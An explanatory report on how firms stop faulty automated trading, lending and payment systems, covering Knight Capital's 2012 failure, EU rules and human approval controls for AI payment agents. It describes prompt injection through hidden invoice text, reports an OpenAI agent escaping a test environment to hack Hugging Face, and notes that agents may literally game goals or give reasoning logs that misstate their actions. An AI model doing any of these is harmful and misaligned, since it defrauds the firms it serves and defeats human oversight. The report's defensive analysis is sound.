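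Blocking a legitimate order can cause losses as well as delay. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for two million shares into the closing auction. They did not see the rejected sale until after the auction. The unmatched purchase drove up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

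### What European supervisors found and now expect

After the Nordic crash, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed how investment firms across the EU used pre-trade controls. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024) lists calibration, hard and soft blocks, governance and outsourcing among the main subjects. Most firms had the controls, but ESMA found their implementation and governance "often divergent and not always robust", according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025).

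Manninen, Pesonen and Åkerfeldt (2024) report the Finnish part of the review in *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers*. They found that every firm limited the value of orders and the number of messages. Some had no price controls of their own and relied on those of a broker or an exchange. One had not tested its controls since introducing them. At some firms the compliance department played no part in the controls, and at one of these, neither did the risk managers. The findings come from written answers by a small number of firms, so they may understate the problems.

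One Finnish firm used its experience to set maximum order values as low as it could without unnecessarily restricting daily trading. This is a sensible starting point, but the firm also has to plan for the rare day when a client legitimately wants to trade far more than usual.

ESMA encourages supervisors to use its 2026 briefing in their inspections, though the briefing is not binding. ESMA expects firms to document how they calibrate each limit and to support their choices with data. Firms should take account of the type of trading, the security's liquidity and volatility, and how much risk they are willing to bear. They should also record how often each control blocks an order, and test the controls before using them and after a major change in the market. If Citigroup had followed these practices, it would have had to reconsider its 15% threshold when the volatility of 2020 subsided.

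Some of the people who monitor breaches of the limits should be independent of the traders and have the power to challenge them. ESMA believes that the head of a trading desk isn't independent enough and that an IT department lacks the necessary powers and tools.

A firm that buys its trading software from a supplier remains responsible for the limits. ESMA expects the firm to help calibrate the limits and to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A firm that outsources risk management, even to another company in the same group, needs one of its own staff to help set the limits. At Citigroup, such a person might have asked why the London desk lacked the block on total value that the New York desk had used for nine years.

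ESMA also explains that the rules on algorithmic trading apply when an algorithm has chosen an order's timing, price or quantity, even if a trader authorises the order. By contrast, a bank can keep a loan decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by meaningfully involving a person.

Some firms now use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often without human intervention. Pre-trade limits suit these systems in one respect, because software can check the size of an order without anyone understanding why the model produced the signal. But firms often base their limits on past trading, and a new model may behave in unprecedented ways. It might signal the sale of shares in 300 companies in the same minute, and the total could be dangerously large even though each order is within its own limit.

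ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals a model could produce when they design their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major untested change, and suggests that firms consider retesting a model after retraining it. The AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so its Article 14 duty to design for human oversight does not apply. But RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and ESMA concludes that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

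## Stopping an automated system that is already running

A faulty system can send orders that stay within every pre-trade limit, and someone then has to stop it while it is trading. The best-known way to do this is a kill function, which halts the system or cancels all its outstanding orders at once. Stopping a system also requires a signal that something is wrong, a person with the authority to act on it, and a safe state for the system to stop in.

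Suppose an algorithm is selling shares for a pension fund, and an alert shows that it has sold 400,000 in ten minutes instead of an hour. The trader who sees the alert must be allowed to stop the sale without first getting a manager's approval. The stop control must halt the algorithm as well as cancel its orders, because an algorithm that is still running will replace the cancelled orders.

A safe state is one the firm can stay in while people find out what went wrong. A fund that stops partway through selling shares is in a safe state, because it still holds the shares it has not sold. But a firm has no safe state when it has bought shares in one market and not yet sold matching shares in another, and stopping then may leave it worse off than carrying on.

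### Who can stop trading

RTS 6, the European Commission regulation that sets the limits on orders, also requires firms to have each algorithm monitored live by the trader in charge of it and by a risk team that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, but the people who receive them need only respond "in a timely manner". During Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022, a five-second alert could have saved the roughly ten minutes the trader took to notice the problem, but not the further three and a half minutes it took to cancel the orders.

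The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, is a companion regulation for exchanges and other trading venues. Together, the two regulations provide several ways to stop trading.

| Means | What it stops | Who can trigger it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's kill function | Any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, on any or all venues | Staff with access to it |
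| The broker's cut-off | Orders from a client who trades through the broker's access | The broker |
| Suspension | A firm's or a trader's access to the exchange | The exchange, by its own choice or at the request of the firm, a regulator or the clearing member that guarantees the firm's trades |
| Cancellation by the exchange | A firm's unexecuted orders | The exchange, if the firm asks because it cannot delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension |
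| Trading halt | Trading by everyone in the affected shares | The exchange's software, automatically |

A firm's compliance staff must always either have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. This gives a say to people who have less to lose than the trader if a profitable strategy stops.

None of these measures reverses a completed trade. RTS 7 requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades when their own systems malfunction, but whether an exchange cancels a member's mistaken trades depends on its published policy.

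A trading halt is useful when nobody yet knows which firm is at fault, but it also interrupts trading for everyone else, including pension funds. ESMA has drafted more detailed rules on mechanisms of this kind, which may be halts, price collars or other measures, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

Stopping one firm would also achieve little if many AI systems sold in response to the same event. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank of England is considering controls that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

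### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software mishandled 212 small customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

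The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

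In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on the router's eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. On that server, a flagged order would still start Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

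| Time in New York | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8:01 | The router processes orders for trading before the market opens. An internal system starts e-mailing staff an error message, "Power Peg disabled". |
| 8:01–9:30 | The system sends 97 of these e-mails. Staff do not usually read such messages, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers handle flagged orders correctly, but the eighth keeps sending new ones. Senior staff see large positions building up in one account. |
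| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Technology staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, where flagged orders now start Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop, after more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. |

Going back to an earlier version is a sensible remedy for a faulty scoring model, but at Knight it spread the fault because the earlier version contained it. Staff could have avoided this by disconnecting the router before they changed anything. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident and that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

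Knight's staff also had poor information. The positions appeared in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it. The screen also lagged during heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router.

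### What each minute cost

The first warning came at 8:01 and the erroneous trading began at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to intervene. If an employee had taken 20 minutes to notice the e-mails, 30 to work out what they meant and 5 to disconnect the server, the response would have taken 55 minutes and Knight would have lost nothing. In reality, nobody at Knight detected the problem before the market opened.

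After 9:30 it was too late to prevent the first bad trades, but people could still have prevented most of the later ones. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but deciding what to do took most of the 45 minutes.

A loss of $460 million spread evenly over that time is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The loss per minute probably rose during the morning, because Knight lost the money on positions it had to get rid of, and a larger position is harder to sell without moving the price. The table compares an even loss with one that grows with the square of the time.

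| Router stopped after | Even loss | Loss that grows with the square of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $10m | $0.2m |
| 5 minutes | $51m | $5.7m |
| 15 minutes | $153m | $51m |
| 45 minutes | $460m | $460m |

On the second assumption, the last minute alone cost about $20 million.

Either way, staff should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause. Suppose a needless five-minute disconnection at the open would have cost Knight $500,000 in lost business. If a real fault cost $51 million over those five minutes, disconnecting was the cheaper choice as soon as staff thought there was a 1% chance that the fault was real. If it cost $5.7 million, the threshold was about 8%.

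Software could have acted even faster. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, so growing at the average rate, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight already had software that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they reached their loss limits, but the firm had not linked the account's limit to the router.

### When stopping does harm

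Knight was still at risk after it stopped the router. It owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Gains on one side would often partly offset losses on the other. If all share prices had risen by 1%, Knight would have gained $35 million on the shares it owned and lost $31.5 million on those it had to buy back. If it had sold the shares it owned but had to stop trading before buying back the others, the same rise would have cost it $31.5 million.

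A stop can also hurt other investors. Some firms continuously offer to buy and sell shares, and the pension fund's algorithm relies on such offers to find buyers. If a large firm cancels all its offers at once, the algorithm may have to accept much lower prices. The European Commission therefore requires firms, in RTS 6, to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. They also need another way to manage the remaining orders and positions.

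Customers notice within seconds when a bank stops payments. Suppose a bank's fraud model fails and approves every payment. The bank sends 36,000 payments an hour, each fraud costs €900, and each delayed payment costs the customer €5 in inconvenience. The bank could stop all payments or hold only large payments to new recipients, which account for 2% of payments and 80% of fraud.

| Frauds per hour | Keep paying | Hold risky payments only | Stop all payments |
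| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | €1,800 | €3,960 | €180,000 |
| 40 | €36,000 | €10,800 | €180,000 |
| 2,000 | €1,800,000 | €363,600 | €180,000 |

At an ordinary level of fraud, the bank's best option is to keep paying while it repairs the model. Stopping completely is cheapest only above about 980 frauds an hour. Staff will not know the true fraud rate at the time, so the bank has to decide in advance what evidence, such as a jump in complaints, would justify each step.

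The trader in charge of the pension fund's sale would face a similar choice if the algorithm began to behave oddly on one exchange with 1.2 million shares still unsold.

| Response | What the trader does | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop | Cancels every order and switches off the algorithm | The price may fall while the fund still holds 1.2 million shares |
| Partial stop | Stops sending orders to that exchange | The algorithm itself may be at fault and misbehave elsewhere |
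| Reduced limits | Caps sales at 5,000 shares a minute | A real fault keeps doing harm, only more slowly |
| Manual handling | Sells the remaining shares by hand | A person is much slower than the algorithm |

Selling 2,400 orders of 500 shares would take 20 hours at 30 seconds each, so the trader would have to sell in larger blocks, probably at worse prices.

To stop only part of a system, a firm also has to know where the fault is. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets them cancel some orders and leave the rest. Knight's staff could not trace the positions they saw to their source, so they had no sound basis for choosing which part to stop.

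### Stopping a lending model

A lender usually has more time than a trading firm to stop a faulty model, but the work afterwards takes longer. Once the trading firm stops its system, it has a list of positions to sell or hedge. The people a lender's model wrongly refused still have no loan after the lender switches it off, and most do not know that anything went wrong.

Suppose the courier's bank receives 400 applications a day, and a new version of its model refuses 30% of applicants when it should refuse 25%. The bank notices after 21 days. By then the model has refused 2,520 people, about 420 of them wrongly.

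Once the bank has traced all 2,520 through its version records and scored them again, it knows which refusals were wrong. It should then reopen those applications without waiting for complaints, explain the mistake and offer the terms that applied at the time. Some applicants will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and reopening their applications will not recover the extra interest they have paid.

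Analysts could not take over all the lending while the model is off. German risk analysts described making about one and a half decisions each a day. At that pace, 400 daily applications would require 267 analysts. If the fault affects only self-employed people and they make up 5% of applicants, 14 analysts would be enough, and the model could keep handling everyone else.

A lender can also stop only the refusals or only the approvals. If the model refuses too many people, the lender can send out the approvals and hold the refusals until someone has checked the model. Those applicants wait a few days longer, but nobody receives a wrong refusal in the meantime. If the model approves too many, the lender should hold the approvals, because under the Consumer Credit Directive it generally cannot undo a mistaken approval once the consumer has signed.

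### How prepared banks are

In 2026, American bank examiners were asking about kill switches, human oversight and plans for failures during routine examinations, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which relies on unnamed sources. They wanted banks to identify who may step in when a system fails (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). The examiners were gathering information and did not prescribe particular controls.

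Euro area supervisors asked banks to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. A source quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) said significant gaps remained at some firms.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework links the strength of controls to the harm a system could do, not to how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need a better stop function than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

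*OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, lists kill switches among the OCC framework's notable themes. Examiners may also consider whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework creates no enforceable standards.

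The most widely reported figure on banks' readiness comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). The company, which sells compliance services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April and asked which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The rest chose compensating and helping customers or preparing for attacks on AI systems.

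The American Banker headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* misstates this result. A press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) likewise describes the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". But respondents were naming their weakest area, not reporting what their bank lacked. They had to name exactly one, whether their bank had four excellent procedures or none. The result shows that many bankers consider shutdown a relative weakness, but it is consistent with any number of banks having a kill switch, from none to all.

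Duffus and May (2026), who both work for Wolters Kluwer, argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that few banks can say who is authorised to stop a faulty AI system, and that even a kill switch may be of little use to a bank that can't. Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure supports their point, since its senior staff saw the problem but nobody had a rule for when to disconnect the system.

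### Rehearsing a stop

The European Commission requires firms to test their algorithm shutdown arrangements every year. Firms must also periodically test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. The annual test at twice the firm's recent peak volume must also cover the kill function, because a control that works when there are few orders may fail when there are many.

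A useful rehearsal introduces a fault into a test copy of the trading system without telling the people on duty when it will happen. Suppose a firm records these times:

| Event | Time |
| --- | --- |
| The fault begins | 10:00:00 |
| An alert appears | 10:00:04 |
| The employee monitoring the system notices it | 10:01:30 |
| The head of trading answers the phone and decides to stop | 10:06:30 |
| The test exchange confirms that no orders remain | 10:07:10 |

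The stop took 7 minutes and 10 seconds, which would have cost about $73 million at Knight's average rate of loss. Reaching the head of trading took five of those minutes. If the employee on duty had been able to decide within 30 seconds, the stop would have taken 2 minutes and 40 seconds and cost about $27 million. The firm would then have to accept some false alarms without punishing the employee for them.

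The firm should also record how many orders went out after the stop command, what positions remained, and whether the staff's figures matched the exchange's. It should repeat the exercise with the usual decision-maker on holiday and the firm's kill function disabled, so that staff have to ask the exchange to cancel the orders. Under RTS 7, the European Commission requires exchanges to document the results of their continuity tests and send them to senior management. Investment firms could sensibly do the same.

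Rehearsals can cause accidents as well. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing that problem without considering whether it could block erroneous orders from its other systems. The record of a test should therefore include confirmation that someone has removed the test data and restored the normal settings.

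Restarting a system needs practice too. Under RTS 7, exchanges should be able to resume trading within about two hours of a disruption. After a stop that long, a bank's payment queue may contain transfers that customers have since made another way. A rehearsal should test whether customers can cancel those transfers before the bank releases the queue.

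## Human approval for AI agents that move money

When a bank restarts its payment system after a stop, customers have already ordered every transfer in the queue. Some AI agents now also decide which transfers to order. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as e-mail, databases and payment accounts.

Suppose the medical laboratory that hired the courier uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The laboratory receives about 30 invoices each working day. For each invoice, the agent looks up the order and checks whether the goods arrived. It may write to the supplier about a discrepancy or pay early to get a discount. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

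Developers can list everything that a scoring model or the pension fund's trading algorithm can do, because the model only turns a fixed set of facts into a number and the algorithm only places orders for the same shares. Nobody can write such a list for the agent, because it could use eight tools over ten steps per invoice in more than a billion different sequences, even before counting everything it might write in an e-mail.

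In a speech covered by ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, the US national bank regulator, compared banks' use of AI with the history of electronic trading. In both cases, software first supplied information to people, then worked alongside them and finally acted for them. Hsu said that the risks of weak controls increase steeply through these stages, and that banks should have controls in place before moving to the next one.

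TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported using AI agents, although more than half of those were still running pilots.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warned in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. The laboratory's agent takes about 300 steps a day. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, about one day in four will contain at least one error. A person who spent 30 seconds checking each step would need two and a half hours a day, as long as it takes to pay 30 invoices by hand at five minutes each.

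The laboratory can still control the few agent actions that could do serious harm. Money can leave only through certain accounts, and it can reach a fraudster only if someone has entered the fraudster's bank details.

### What the laboratory's agent may do

The laboratory first writes down the agent's purpose, which is to pay for goods and services it has ordered and received. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* suggests that banks define such boundaries in testable terms. The instruction "Pay only invoices that match an order and a delivery record" is testable, unlike "Manage our payments sensibly," because software can compare the three documents before any money moves.

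An agent's approved purpose can rule out actions that look sensible. Suppose the agent moves €200,000 of the laboratory's idle cash to a savings account that pays 2 percentage points more, which would earn the laboratory an extra €4,000 a year. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the OCC would allow its examiners to treat activity outside an approved purpose as a control failure even if the result appears reasonable. This is strict, but the laboratory has set no limits for investments, so nothing would have stopped the agent from making a bad one.

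Account permissions let software enforce the purpose. The FSB's draft recommends the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires. The laboratory's agent can read orders and delivery records but cannot edit them. It can pay from a separate account with a small balance, but it cannot add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details.

This separation matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An invoice might contain white text on a white background that gives a new account number and marks it as verified. If the agent could both update the number and send the payment, an attacker could steal from the laboratory with one forged invoice.

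Spending limits cap losses if the other controls fail. The agent may pay up to €5,000 at a time and €20,000 a day without approval. If every other check failed and the finance manager read the list of payments each evening, the laboratory could lose €20,000 before anyone noticed. If the manager read it once a week, the loss could reach €100,000 over five working days.

These limits belong in the payment software, where the agent cannot change them. Instructions to the agent may influence its behaviour but do not block payments. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* mentions an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

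### Which payments wait for a person

Some payments need human approval before they go out. The laboratory could use the cost rule for reviewing fraud alerts to set an amount above which approval is required. But a fake invoice may be for an ordinary amount, so approval is also required if a supplier's bank details are new, if an invoice exceeds the order by more than 2%, or if payments to one supplier would exceed €5,000 in a week. The payment software checks these conditions itself, so an agent that has accepted a forged invoice cannot classify the payment as routine.

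| Request | What the software finds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €430 for gloves | Matches the order and delivery; known account | Paid |
| €1,900 from the courier | Matches her contract; new bank account | Waits |
| €2,600 for chemicals | The order was for €2,000 | Waits |
| Three bills of €4,000 from a cleaning firm in one week | The second takes the total above €5,000 | First paid; the others wait |
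| €18,000 for a centrifuge | Matches the order and delivery; above €5,000 | Waits |
| €900 for an entry in a trade directory | No order | Refused |
| €75,000 for a blood analyser | Above the agent's absolute limit of €50,000 | Refused; the finance manager handles it separately |
| €200,000 for a savings account | No invoice | Refused |

The courier's invoice is genuine, and the account number on it is new because she has just opened a business account. If the approval screen showed only her name and the amount, the approver couldn't see that the account had changed. The screen should show the old and new account numbers side by side. The approver should then phone the courier on the number the laboratory already had, because a fraudster would put their own phone number on a forged invoice.

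If nobody responds to the request, the money stays in the laboratory's account. This protects the laboratory but leaves the courier unpaid, and the contract provides more than half her income. The laboratory therefore needs a deputy approver who receives the request if it is still unanswered after, say, one working day. If the payment went through automatically at that point, it would no longer require human approval, and a fraudster could get paid by waiting for a public holiday to make the request.

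An approval should cover one amount, one invoice and one account, and lapse if any of them changes. Otherwise the agent could send the €18,000 to a different account after a manager has approved the centrifuge. The laboratory might also require a second approver for a purchase this large. The FSB's draft lists such dual authorisation as an option for transactions above a certain value.

### Records and revocation

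For every approved payment, the laboratory records who approved it, what the screen showed and the exact terms. The FSB's draft suggests that firms also log the agent's key intermediate steps, including the tools and data it used, its reasoning at each decision point and its own assessment of whether it succeeded.

The log of the agent's reasoning needs some caution because the agent writes it, and a fluent explanation may not match what caused the action. The bank's record of the transfer and the database's record of what the agent opened are better evidence. By comparing these records with the agent's permissions, the laboratory might discover that an agent meant to pay for gloves has started reading staff salaries.

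Revocation withdraws some or all of an agent's permissions, so it can be much narrower than a kill function. The laboratory could withdraw the agent's permission to pay one suspicious supplier and let it keep paying the others.

Revocation must also cover payments the agent has already scheduled and work it has delegated. Suppose the finance manager discovers at 11:00 that the agent has acted on a forged invoice, and closes its access to the bank. Two payments it scheduled for the afternoon will still go out unless someone cancels them. If the agent had passed part of its work to a second agent, the second agent may have its own login. The laboratory needs an up-to-date list of scheduled payments and logins so that it can cancel the payments and disable the logins.

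### A customer's consent as a signed mandate

The laboratory sets its own limits and can check them against its own records. When a customer shops through an agent, the shop, the card network and her bank all have to rely on instructions she gave only to the agent. Payment protocols address this with a mandate, a digital record of what she authorised, which she signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone who receives the mandate can verify the signature, and verification fails if someone has changed any detail, such as the price.

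Google published one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Suppose the nurse in Leipzig has saved enough to buy her washing machine outright and asks an agent to find one. In the protocol's first version, if she is present when the agent is ready to buy, she signs a *cart mandate* for the chosen machine at a stated price. If she wants the agent to buy one later without her, she signs an *intent mandate* in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A separate *payment mandate* shows the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.

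| | Customer present | Customer absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she signs | The final basket and price | Conditions for a later purchase |
| When she signs | Just before payment | Perhaps weeks before |
| Mistakes she can prevent | Any that she notices in the basket | Only those that her conditions rule out |
| How she changes her mind | She doesn't sign | She revokes the mandate before the agent uses it |

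When the nurse is absent, she approves a rule instead of a purchase. If the rule is "a washing machine for under €500", the agent could buy a used one without a warranty, or one too wide for her kitchen. A mandate for one new machine of a named model, at no more than €500 including delivery, by the end of the month, prevents these mistakes. Without the word "one", the agent might buy a second machine after a delivery delay. But narrower conditions also make the agent more likely to find nothing to buy.

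The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token, which replaces the card number and is tied to that agent and to the customer's permissions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from a malicious program. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, to give customers, shops and banks a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised.

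These schemes provide much better evidence than a chat history, especially when the nurse and the shop disagree about what she ordered. But a valid signature doesn't prove that she understood the conditions or that the agent chose well within them. An attacker who manipulates the agent could still make it buy an overpriced machine for €499.

The law on disputed transfers by AI agents is unsettled. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Crowell & Moring point out that giving an agent access to an account does not by itself settle whether the customer authorised a disputed transfer or who is liable for it. The answer also depends on the customer's instructions, the method of access, who operates the agent and the circumstances of the transfer. A mandate would help establish the customer's instructions.

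### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final practices

The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026 as a non-binding "menu" of 12 practices for financial firms. For highly autonomous AI, it pointed to a human in command who sets the system's boundaries. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that the FSB chose this approach because reviewing every decision does not scale. The laboratory uses both boundaries and individual review: its finance manager sets the boundaries for glove payments and approves the centrifuge payment individually.

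The draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, but its example for payments was a transaction above a certain value. In the final practices of 15 October, the FSB asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. CNA reports that the final text also calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. Value alone is not enough to decide which payments need approval. The courier's €1,900 invoice would fall below most value thresholds, yet the new account number makes it riskier than an €18,000 payment to a company the laboratory has paid for years.

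According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB's final practices link how closely firms oversee an AI system to the importance and risk of its use and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB leaves firms to set the triggers for human approval based on these factors. Two banks could therefore both follow the practices while one requires approval at €1,000 and the other at €100,000.

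The FSB also withdrew the draft's comparison of agents to employees. The draft had suggested that, as firms use more agents, they adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". Some of those controls also suit agents. A firm should give a new agent limited access, name a supervisor for it and close its account when it is no longer in use, as it does for an employee.

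Comparing an agent to an employee is misleading where it implies that the agent will understand instructions as an employee would. If the finance manager sets the goal "no overdue invoices by Friday", an employee would know not to pay the bills that the laboratory is disputing. An agent might pay them all, or ask every supplier for a later due date, and either would meet the goal as written. The final practices instead warn that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm may therefore need to reassess an agent it has already approved, even if the underlying model is the same.

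The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents partly because of comments on the draft. In its response, JPMorganChase strongly supported practices that focus on outcomes and are proportionate to an AI system's use and impact. The Global Financial Markets Association welcomed the consultation in a letter of 21 July (GFMA, 2026).

Proportionality spares a large bank from requiring the same approvals for an agent that books meeting rooms as for one that sends money. Its weakness is that the firm judges how serious the harm would be. A bank may rate a misdirected €800 as a minor loss, but for a tenant it could be the month's rent. The firm should therefore count the harm to the customer when it sets the triggers for approval, and it could let customers add their own, such as approval for any payment to a new recipient. The draft addressed customers' interests in other ways, by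 listing the ability to appeal AI decisions as a form of oversight and by warning that customers may be unable to challenge a decision if a firm does not adequately disclose its use of AI.

### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

The examiners' framework of 4 November 2026 deals mainly with the generative and agentic AI that the OCC's April guidance on model risk left out. Its illustrative scale sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Crowell & Moring reproduce the profiles and examples.

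| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly autonomously; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, with a person on the loop | AI-assisted loan underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
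| 3, moderate | Supports decisions, with a person in the loop; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no access to customer or financial data; fully under human control | General questions from employees |

Steptoe lists seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the bank built or bought the system. Giving the system a new permission can raise the risk even if the model stays the same. If an American bank offered the laboratory's agent to its business customers, the agent would probably belong in Tier 1. If the agent could only prepare payments for a person to send, it might belong in a lower tier, although the irreversibility of the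 payments would still be a reason to place it higher.

Banks therefore have a reason to report that a person approves each action, just as European lenders have one to add a nominal human to avoid the rules on automated decisions. Examiners can check whether that person actually reviews the actions. National Law Review reports that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action. According to the OCC, a high volume of approvals or monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene can undermine oversight. Crowell & Moring add that banks should not let the human role shrink to "a nominal click", and that they may have to prove their oversight with records of approvals and interventions.

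The framework gives examiners questions to ask but little power to insist on answers. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework uses permissive language, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal supervisory finding, only if a bank has broken the law or followed an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, so departing from the framework is not sufficient grounds.

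A bank whose approvers click "approve" without reading may therefore receive no formal finding until something goes wrong, unless the practice already poses a serious enough financial risk. But existing law still applies to its agents' actions. If an agent misleads a borrower about a fee, the bank can be liable under consumer protection law even if an employee approved the message. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that, after such an error, the OCC suggests banks identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the remedy is complete.

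### Approval fatigue and automated monitoring

Asking for more approvals can make each one less useful, because people lose attention when they approve many requests that turn out to be harmless. This approval fatigue is a form of automation bias, and the design of the approval process can make it worse, as Citigroup's warning window did.

Suppose the laboratory is deciding whether to require human approval for all 30 daily payments or only the five that meet its triggers. The catch rates below are invented to illustrate a real trade-off.

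| | All payments | Triggers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests a day | 30 | 5 |
| Share of harmful payments that reach the approver | 100% | 70% |
| Share of those that the approver catches | 30% | 80% |
| Share of all harmful payments caught | 30% | 56% |

Requiring human approval for every payment would be better only if the approver could still catch more than 56% of the harmful payments at 30 requests a day. The laboratory would have to test this on its own staff. The FSB's draft recommends looking for patterns in approvals, such as people consistently accepting an agent's recommendations without changing them.

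The approval request should show why the payment was held and take the amount, account number and order directly from the original records. If the agent writes the summary, a forged invoice that has misled the agent will probably mislead the approver too. The laboratory should also block payments it would never allow, since asking a person about them only adds to the queue.

According to the FSB's draft, firms with many AI agents may need other AI systems to monitor the agents and alert people to problems, with the firm and its staff remaining accountable. Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 payments a month for its customers, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful payments and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 109 alerts, nine of them real. At six minutes each, a person could review the alerts in about 11 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all the payments.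 About one alert in 12 would be real, which is often enough to keep the reviewer attentive.

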